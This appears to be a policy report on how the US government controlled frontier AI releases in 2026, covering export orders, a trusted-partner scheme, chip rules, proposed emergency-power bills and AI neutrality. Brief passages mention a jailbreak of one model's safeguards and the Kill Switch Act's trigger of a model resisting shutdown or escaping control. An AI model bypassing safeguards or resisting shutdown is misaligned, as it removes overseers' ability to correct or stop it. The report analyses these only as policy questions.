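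The order restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans without fixing the flaw. The order also barred foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix it. Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate this effect when they write that such a ban locks out most engineers at US laboratories. Their figure of up to 70% of technical staff counts people born abroad, many of whom may be citizens or permanent residents and therefore exempt.

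The order makes more sense for Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity block to bypass. The concern with that model was who had access to it. Semafor reported that US officials thought some of Anthropic's partners, apparently including a South Korean telecoms company, were too closely linked to China. A letter naming those partners would have addressed that concern.

Critics in both parties objected most to how much discretion the government had kept. Lutnick's letter gave no technical standard that Anthropic had failed to meet, so other developers could not tell whether they would face similar orders. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies in the same way, although OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic,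 publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the order was politically motivated, but Anthropic can't easily rule that out without published criteria.

The power also affects developers when nobody is using it. Kessler warned the House committee that his bureau could restrict a model's distribution if its developer ignored the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. A developer that expects to lose its main product overnight will probably agree to requests it could legally refuse.

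European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order pushed foreign customers towards Chinese models, which they can download and run without anyone's permission. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

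These companies clearly saw a marketing opportunity, but Z.ai cannot have built a model overnight, and the shift to Chinese models started long before June. By Graylin and Rosenwasser's own figures, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of use in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. In 2026 they made up about 61% of use among its top models. An 18-day order cannot explain most of that growth, and low prices probably explain a good deal of it. The order did give governments already worried about relying on American AI a concrete example to cite.

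In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said much the same in an essay a few days earlier, which called for outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Steven Dickens, an analyst quoted in *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that would keep competitors out. His accusation is a reason to look closely at any statute Anthropic supports, but even a competitor would be better off with published criteria than with the process used in June 2026.

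A statute would still have to allow for emergencies. If a superintelligence's safeguards failed, a government might have only hours to respond, and waiting for a hearing could take too long. The law could permit an immediate suspension that expires after, say, two weeks unless officials show their evidence to a court or an independent panel. The law would also have to cover the developer. The June order let Anthropic's American employees keep using both models while the public had neither, and such an exception could matter more than the ban if the model were a superintelligence.

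### Controlling the chips instead

In November the government used export law on AI again, this time to control computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips by renting them in other countries. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

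"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size is far too small to train a current frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule treats data centres that operate as one system as a single cluster, which makes it harder to avoid the limit by splitting the work between buildings.

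This rule has a much firmer legal basis than the June order. Export law has always covered physical objects such as chips, and the licence applies to their sale or transfer, so BIS did not have to claim that renting computing power is itself an export. The rule also applies to every supplier, and the public has 60 days to comment, though it was already in force when the comment period began. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

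The same rule formally deleted a control category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. The deletion came five months after the government restricted two models by letter, and it removed the most obvious place in the regulations for a general rule about models.

The two measures also affect different people. The June order took a finished product away from its users, most of whom had done nothing wrong. The chip rule targets companies that want to train and run their own models, and ordinary users may never notice it. But it works slowly and cannot recall a model that somebody has already trained.

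Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that chip controls work at all, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap during three years of tightening restrictions. But those developers could rent American chips abroad for much of that time, so the period is a poor test of what stricter controls could do. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing gaps that China had exploited "for years". Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, so the first evidence of the stricter controls' effect will come after that.

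## The US government's list of trusted partners

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government examine any model with strong hacking ability before other outsiders get it, and then to choose the first outside users together with officials. The scheme is formally voluntary, but it has given the White House a say in who gets new frontier models first.

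### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers model releases and gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the scheme. Under clause (a), they must build a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, consults other officials and sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns only cyber capability, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

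Under the voluntary framework, clause (b) lets a developer ask officials whether a model it is still building will be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can work with the government to select those partners, who get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often treat them as a delay before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer could comply and still keep the public waiting for much longer than a month. The order also does not define a trusted partner.

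Clause (c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A later section provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off the partner list cannot use the order to sue. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Most of Anthropic's Glasswing partners are far larger than these organisations.

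The order says little about what officials may do with a model during their 30 days. It lists "use" requirements among the protections for developers, but it leaves the details to the framework and does not limit the government to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A month's lead with a current model is probably worth little outside cybersecurity, but the same lead with a superintelligence could give a government a lasting military or political advantage. In that case, the limits on use might matter more than anything else in the framework.

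### The GPT-5.6 preview

Officials began influencing model releases before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to initially offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it gave about 20 companies a preview.

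Accounts differ on who chose the partners. *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the government had approved the companies' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said customers needed government clearance. But in its written statement, OpenAI says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials received a list and did nothing with it. The reported request for "government-approved" partners makes this reading less likely.

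OpenAI complied, but argued in a statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer systems. Its executives also pointed out that the voluntary framework did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the company had made many changes during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends largely on what those changes were, and closing a serious hole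 in the safeguards would justify 13 days.

In mid-July CNBC reported that developers now needed approval for their partner lists, but the White House denied this. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The denial is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said about clearance in June, unless the White House meant only that no law required approval.

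### Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates its launch to 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department run it with companies that volunteer. According to the White House (2026), it collects vulnerability reports from many industries, coordinates how they are verified and decides which are most urgent. It is also meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's software scans.

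Gold Eagle addresses a weakness of Glasswing, which found flaws much faster than volunteers could repair them. Removing duplicates and ranking the rest should save maintainers time, but somebody still has to write the repairs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers. A central list of unfixed flaws would be especially attractive to them.

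### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, but refused to disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from selected companies, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The next day, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described an exemption for cheaper open models.

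The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. Conner asked which models the framework covered, who could read it and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, has tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and a ban on sharing could end that work.

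Companies that wanted to become trusted partners were confused too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership perhaps one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America". A company that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether to improve its security, hire a lobbyist or stop seeking membership.

On 29 September the administration and the industry published a separate agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and said that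 about ten people would oversee it. According to the text, these steps may later become law.

These promises concern how companies manage their own models and don't change who chooses the early users. Some signatories were already doing part of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust companies so much to police themselves after several hacking incidents involving AI models. External audits could still be useful if auditors are free to report unfavourable findings. Auditors might notice a developer quietly giving favoured customers early access, but only if they are asked to check for it.

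### Is this licensing?

Executive Order 14409 does not create a licensing system, in which a company needs an official's permission before it acts and faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created one, because the president would need authority from a statute and the order cites none. The Congressional Research Service also reads the scheme as stopping short of licensing, and it lists among the scheme's weaknesses the possibility that major developers will decline to take part.

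Critics from both left and right think the scheme is voluntary in name only. Adam Conner makes the fullest argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had already called the order a "de facto involuntary" licensing regime. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described approvals as an opaque, "almost vibes-based system."

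The GPT-5.6 preview supports the critics. OpenAI wanted an open launch, held back because officials asked it to, and launched once they agreed. After the order against Anthropic two weeks earlier, OpenAI had good reason to think it could be next. Jeffrey Kessler later made that risk explicit when he warned Congress in July about developers that ignored the voluntary process.

Conner goes beyond the text in calling the order against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of the promise not to create licensing. Clause (c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and the executive order expressly preserves the agencies' other legal powers, including those over exports. Clause (c) therefore gives developers very little protection, since officials can back up a voluntary request with another legal power.

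In practice, GPT-5.6 therefore needed permission, regardless of what the law required. It is less certain that every covered model now does, because the preview took place before the framework was finished, and the secret terms could be looser or stricter than the improvised ones. The arrangement also puts developers at a disadvantage because they have no decision to challenge once they agree to a request, whereas a company refused an ordinary licence can normally see the criteria and challenge the refusal.

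### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration has reasonable grounds for moving fast. A few weeks of testing before release may reveal ways to abuse a model while there is still time to block them, and the agencies know things about foreign attackers that developers don't. The framework took two months to write, whereas Congress would first have to pass the leading House bill, and officials would then have 180 days to draft its main rules. Several generations of models could appear in that time.

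There are also good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which kinds of attack most worry US officials.

Those reasons apply much less to the procedure. The government could publish the criteria for trusted partners, the maximum length of a review and the name of an office that hears complaints without revealing any test questions. The executive order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, and the White House chose to withhold the rest. The best argument for that choice is probably flexibility. Officials can revise an unpublished framework quickly when a model does something unexpected, though they could also do so to favor friends.

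Conner gives two hypothetical examples of how that might happen. Officials could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while allowing a release by a competitor in which he or his family had invested. Conner offers no evidence that anything similar has occurred. The government has restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which counts somewhat against simple favouritism, although it treated Anthropic much more harshly. Secrecy also prevents officials from proving that they chose partners fairly, if they did.

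Keeping the review framework secret favors established companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) points out that the companies that have read the rules are big ones, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A developer that knows how reviews work can plan a launch around them, but a newcomer may learn the rules only when an official contacts it. The exemption for cheaper open models should spare many small developers, though not one that is about to build a much stronger model. A coalition from left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

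Users on the list also gain an advantage. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before their competitors. That was enough time to fix some software and perhaps start a new product, but hardly enough to dominate a market.

### Proposals to replace it

Amodei's June essay called for a government power to block dangerous releases, with safeguards against its abuse. Two bills introduced in the House on 23 July would each create an emergency power over AI models. The broader bill is the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, names its sponsors, and *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains its terms. The other bill is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*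 (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, names its sponsors.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| When | A model presents an imminent risk of a catastrophe, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | An incident has already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
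| What the order can do | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Cut off users, or stop or shut down the model |
| How long it lasts | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; renewable on a fresh finding | No limit stated |
| How to challenge it | Fast hearing at which the secretary must justify the order, then federal courts | Petition within 48 hours, decision within five days; separate review by a federal appeals court |
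| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act would also create routine oversight. It uses the same computing threshold as California's law, and its duties increase with revenue and spending on AI. The largest companies would have to hire an independent organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to continuously assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. If the assessor found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects.

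If the bill had been law in June, an emergency order against Anthropic would have had to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have made Lutnick defend it at a hearing. An order could also have covered the company's own use of the models, which the June order still allowed for its American staff. But the bill wouldn't necessarily have shortened the suspension, since a provisional order can last 45 days and the June controls lasted 18.

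The bill would be the only federal route for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who gave a different reason, such as access by foreign spies, could arguably still use export law. The bill also covers only orders, not requests like the one that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The sponsors' summary includes no rules for how officials choose trusted partners. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House energy and science committees the day it was introduced.

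The AI Kill Switch Act addresses a narrower danger, a model that escapes control. Large AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, and officials could order them to do so only after an incident, so they could not use this power to block a release. The reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards probably would not have qualified, because nobody reported serious damage. The bill also applies only to companies that offer such systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. It would not cover a developer that built a superintelligence and sold nothing, even though that system could be the one that most needs a way to be shut down.

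Conner accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants every restriction to be subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress, whichever legal power the government uses. Applying these protections to every legal power would close the export-law gap in the FRONTIER Act. The override is the least promising part, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Disclosure might achieve the most if it extended to informal requests. A duty to publish, within a few days, any request to delay or limit a model would have covered the GPT-5.6 preview, which a court could not easily have reviewed.

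Senators were working on their own bill. A September draft would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported on 1 October that a Republican objection had blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

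## AI neutrality: a duty to serve customers on equal terms

These bills deal with dangerous models, and none would stop a developer from cutting off an honest customer for commercial reasons, as Anthropic did to the startup Windsurf in June 2025. Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and checks software on request, and relied on Claude models, which it paid to use through Anthropic's API. By April its sales were running at $100 million a year. Then the press reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Within a month, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose access to Claude models.

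*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) records two explanations from Anthropic for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. A spokesperson said the company was saving its capacity for "sustainable partnerships", and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Another possible motive is that Anthropic was selling its own coding agent, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf for its competitors. Windsurf's planned sale to OpenAI later fell through, so it is hard to tell how much harm the cut-off did by itself. By November 2025 Windsurf had a new owner and offered more than 20 models, including Claude.

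A supplier can also hurt a customer without cutting it off, by slowing its requests, rationing them, charging more or holding back new versions. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson and Celani (2026) think this is a more likely danger than a cutoff, because small delays can ruin a coding assistant and outsiders can rarely see what caused them. Ramzanali and Rajan cite some evidence of such treatment, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finding that a large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for its best chips to serve a partner that develops models.

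### The Vanderbilt proposal

Ramzanali and Rajan's report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, includes a draft statute. Its main rule would bar a company that offers a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build products) from discriminating unjustly or unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers. The rule covers charges, including discounts and free trials, as well as access, speed, usage limits, reliability and the model versions each customer can use.

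The comparison includes customers that the developer owns, invests in or partners with, and customers that have invested in the developer. For example, OpenAI's startup fund has invested in Harvey, a legal technology company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would have to serve Harvey's competitors equally well.

The draft bans some practices outright. A provider could not:

- bundle a model with a product that customers don't need in order to use it
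- favour affiliated companies when computing capacity is short
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once
- use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on quality and refusing service. They could still charge more for a faster service. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* explains that the duty is to treat customers who buy the same tier equally.

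The draft sets no threshold for size, computing power or market share, and it defines a foundation model loosely enough to include a small company's spam filter. Legislators could easily fix that. A more serious limit is that the duty begins only when a company offers a model to others, so it would not apply to a developer that built a superintelligence and kept it to itself. According to the report, the rule should cover a provider's "own uses", but the draft statute mentions only customers. A developer might therefore comply while selling an old model and giving its own researchers a far better one.

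The case for acting now rests partly on how concentrated the market is. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates published in December 2025 by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic. Menlo estimated that Anthropic received 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. These figures are a year old, and the shares can change quickly as customers move. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023.

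Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rule. They suggest the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new digital regulator, and would consider letting state attorneys general and injured companies sue. The draft sets no penalties. They see four routes to neutrality: an act of Congress, an FTC rule against unfair methods of competition, court orders in antitrust cases, and voluntary commitments. They prefer an act of Congress because an FTC rule would certainly end up in court, antitrust cases would deal with one developer at a time, and companies have little reason to bind themselves. States could also pass their own neutrality laws, as California did for broadband in 2018.

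### From railways to broadband

English courts have held innkeepers to a similar duty since at least the fourteenth century, and Congress applied it to railways in the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. A farmer with only one railway nearby had no other practical way to reach distant markets, so the railway could ruin him by charging his competitor less. Ramzanali and Rajan took their main rule from the Communications Act of 1934, which bars telephone companies from unjust or unreasonable discrimination.

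In 2003 the legal scholar Tim Wu proposed a similar rule for broadband, later known as net neutrality. Internet providers had an incentive to discriminate against services that competed with their own, and Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, recall that some blocked or slowed competing phone, file-sharing and video services. The FCC last adopted net neutrality rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, ruling that the commission lacked the authority to make them. That ruling supports Ramzanali and Wheeler's preference for a statute.

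The comparison with railways and broadband is only partly convincing. Many households have only one or two broadband suppliers, but a company building an application can choose between at least three leading AI developers or run an open-weight model itself. Switching still costs money, because the company must adapt and retest its product, and it may lose users who wanted a particular model. AI also differs from a telephone network, which carries messages unchanged, because a model writes the answer. People reasonably hold a developer partly responsible for what its model writes, so a duty to serve every lawful customer needs more exceptions for AI than it did for telephones.

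### Structural separation and other tools

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) consider equal treatment one tool among several, and often not the best. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls one layer can use it to favour its own business in the layers above.

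Structural separation bars a company from competing with the customers who rely on its services. The Hepburn Act of 1906, for example, barred railways from carrying most goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. Narechania and Sitaraman think separation would be most useful between cloud computing and the layers above it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could then rent out computing power but not compete with the model developers who rent it.

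Such a rule is easier to enforce than equal treatment, since a regulator only has to check whether a company runs a prohibited business. To enforce equal treatment, officials must monitor prices and service, or rely on complaints from businesses that may be afraid of their supplier.

Separation alone would probably not have helped Windsurf. If the law had barred Anthropic from selling Claude Code, Anthropic would still have competed with OpenAI in selling models, and Kaplan gave that competition as the reason for the cut-off. Narechania and Sitaraman note that a separated supplier can still choose which customers to serve, and they recommend equal-treatment rules alongside separation. The boundary between a model and an application may also fade. A coding agent is a distinct product today, but if a superintelligence could write any software on request, there would be little left to separate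 from the model.

Interoperability rules make it easier to leave a supplier. Telephone regulators required companies to connect to each other's networks and to let departing customers keep their numbers. A common API would let an application developer switch to a different company's model without rewriting much code. It would have made losing Claude less disruptive for Windsurf, though it would not have made another model as good at coding. Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend public options, such as government-funded computing, and cooperatives owned and controlled by their users.

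### Refusals, early access and copying

A duty to treat customers equally could conflict with the restricted releases of 2026, and the Vanderbilt draft resolves only part of the conflict.

The proposal is clearest about when providers may refuse customers on safety grounds. A provider doesn't have to serve a company controlled by a foreign adversary, a legal category that includes China and Russia, or anyone on US lists of sanctioned or dangerous entities. Ramzanali and Rajan also want exceptions for illegal activity, fraud and security risks, but the clause meant to create them is badly worded. Read literally, it exempts providers from having to protect against malicious activity, though Ramzanali and Rajan plainly meant to let providers refuse service in order to protect against it.

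Even with better wording, the draft would not settle whether a developer may refuse an honest but careless customer, such as a laboratory with weak security that wants a model that can design viruses. The developer would have to argue that its refusal was reasonable, or that the laboratory was not comparable to those it had approved. Its case would be stronger if it had applied the same written criteria to every applicant. Safeguards that block the same requests from all customers would not normally count as discrimination.

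The draft does not directly address selling to trusted partners first. The rule covers which versions are available to each customer, so under it Anthropic would have needed to justify giving Claude Mythos Preview to some companies and refusing their competitors. It could have argued that Microsoft, whose software runs in hospitals and government offices worldwide, was not in the same position as a small software company. That argument is weaker for JPMorganChase, because other large banks also run critical systems.

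The draft also forbids a provider from favouring its investors when it allocates scarce computing "or other resources", even if the preference is reasonable. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and all four were launch partners in Glasswing. A court would have to decide whether early access to a model counts as a resource under this rule, and whether the security exception covers it.

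OpenAI might have been more vulnerable to a discrimination complaint from a company left out of its GPT-5.6 preview. The draft protects providers that are obeying the law, but the government's request was formally voluntary, so OpenAI could not have cited a legal obligation to exclude the company. Congress could avoid this problem by permitting early access for a short, fixed period under published criteria that give investors no advantage.

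The draft also doesn't address whether a developer may block a customer that trains a competing model on its answers. It would let Anthropic refuse Chinese laboratories as companies controlled by a foreign adversary. Anthropic could cite the exception for illegal activity to refuse an American or European company, but breaking a supplier's terms of use is not necessarily illegal. A ban on copying that applied to every customer would probably be lawful because it treats them all alike, while a ban on serving competitors probably would not be. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid a provider from dropping a customer just because they compete in another market.

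Real disputes can involve both issues. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter article written by ChatGPT, reports that Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic said OpenAI had broken terms that restrict using Claude to build a competing product. In January 2026, Anthropic reportedly restricted use of Claude by xAI, another AI developer, through the coding tool Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's position but do not discuss whether Anthropic had reason to fear copying.

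### Investment and the meaning of equal service

Opponents of neutrality rules have long argued that companies will invest less if they cannot control how others use what they build. Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* quotes Ed Whitacre, the head of a large telephone company, who complained in 2005 that internet businesses wanted to "use my pipes free". The article replies that subscribers were already paying for the network. AI developers likewise charge their API customers, and a neutrality rule would let them set their prices. But it would make owning an application less valuable to a developer, who could no longer favour it.

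In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a little market power encourages innovation, as patents do, and that governments should do nothing for now. Competitors regularly match the best models about six months later at a fraction of the cost, so a customer that loses access can soon find something nearly as good. Their strongest criticism is of utility-style price and quality controls. Neutrality is milder because it does not control the general level of prices.

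Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary leaders can do as much harm as one lasting monopolist, since small advantages grow quickly in a fast-moving market. They add that a self-improving model might make a temporary lead permanent. Goldstein and Salib have the better evidence on today's coding tools, given how far market shares moved in two years. Their argument is much weaker for superintelligence, because a company that has to wait six months for access might never catch up.

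Equal service is also hard to define. Besanson and Celani accept that a developer's own application may run faster for innocent reasons, such as being in the same data centre as the model. They propose an audit that compares the service the application receives with that of outside customers in the same region, on the same service tier and under the same load. If the slowest response times or the rates of refused requests differed by more than about 15% for a week, the developer would have to explain the gap with documented reasons. Auditors would not need the model's weights or users' private data.

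Besanson and Celani would impose the duty only on a provider that many products depend on, that is clearly ahead of the alternatives and that competes with its own customers. This seems better than covering everyone who offers a model, since a small provider has little power to abuse. Their audit should work well for speed and reliability, but it could easily miss the advantage a developer gains by training its model to work best with its own coding agent, since every customer would still get the same model at the same speed.

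### What competition law already requires

US law imposes no general duty on AI developers to serve customers on equal terms. Antitrust law can punish some refusals to deal, but in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court was wary of forcing even a dominant company to help its rivals. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products, has not passed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers brought an antitrust suit against AI developers in September, but it concerns an alleged agreement to slow AI development rather than unequal treatment of customers.

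The European Union has gone further with its Digital Markets Act, which bars very large platforms, called gatekeepers, from favouring their own services. But the act applies only to listed types of service, such as search engines, and generative AI is not on the list. An AI company can become a gatekeeper only if its product fits an existing category, according to a white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre. The European Commission published its first review of the act on 28 April 2026 and proposed no change to the law, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*.

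The European Commission's *DMA Review* leaves open the possibility of treating some AI services as virtual assistants, which are on the DMA's list of core platform services. That category fits a chatbot much better than API access to a model, so it might not protect a company like Windsurf.

The closest existing case concerns access to WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the business version of the service, leaving only its own. It let them back in March 2026 for a fee. On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the earlier terms within five working days. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) bases the order on the EU's general ban on abusing a dominant position. The order rests on a preliminary finding. According to Chan (2026), in *EU orders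 Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, it lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it.

Even this emergency procedure took almost eight months from the ban to the order, whereas Windsurf had five days to find another supplier. A neutrality statute would need a much faster way to restore service.

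Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get free use of a product that European businesses pay for. The Commission reasoned that the fee had not restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A supplier can exclude a competitor by setting a price the competitor cannot afford, so officials who enforce a duty of access may also have to decide what price is reasonable.

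## Setting the price of AI as electricity prices are set

American regulators have set the prices electricity companies may charge for more than a century. They add a fair profit to what it costs a company to provide its service, then divide the total by the amount of electricity it sells. Narechania and Sitaraman think governments should consider controlling AI companies' prices in a similar way, because AI may tend towards monopoly as power grids do.

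### What frontier access costs

Developers charge business customers by the token, and a token a model writes usually costs five times as much as one it reads. The table gives standard prices per million tokens in early December 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

| Model | Tokens read | Tokens written |
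|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | $4 | $20 |
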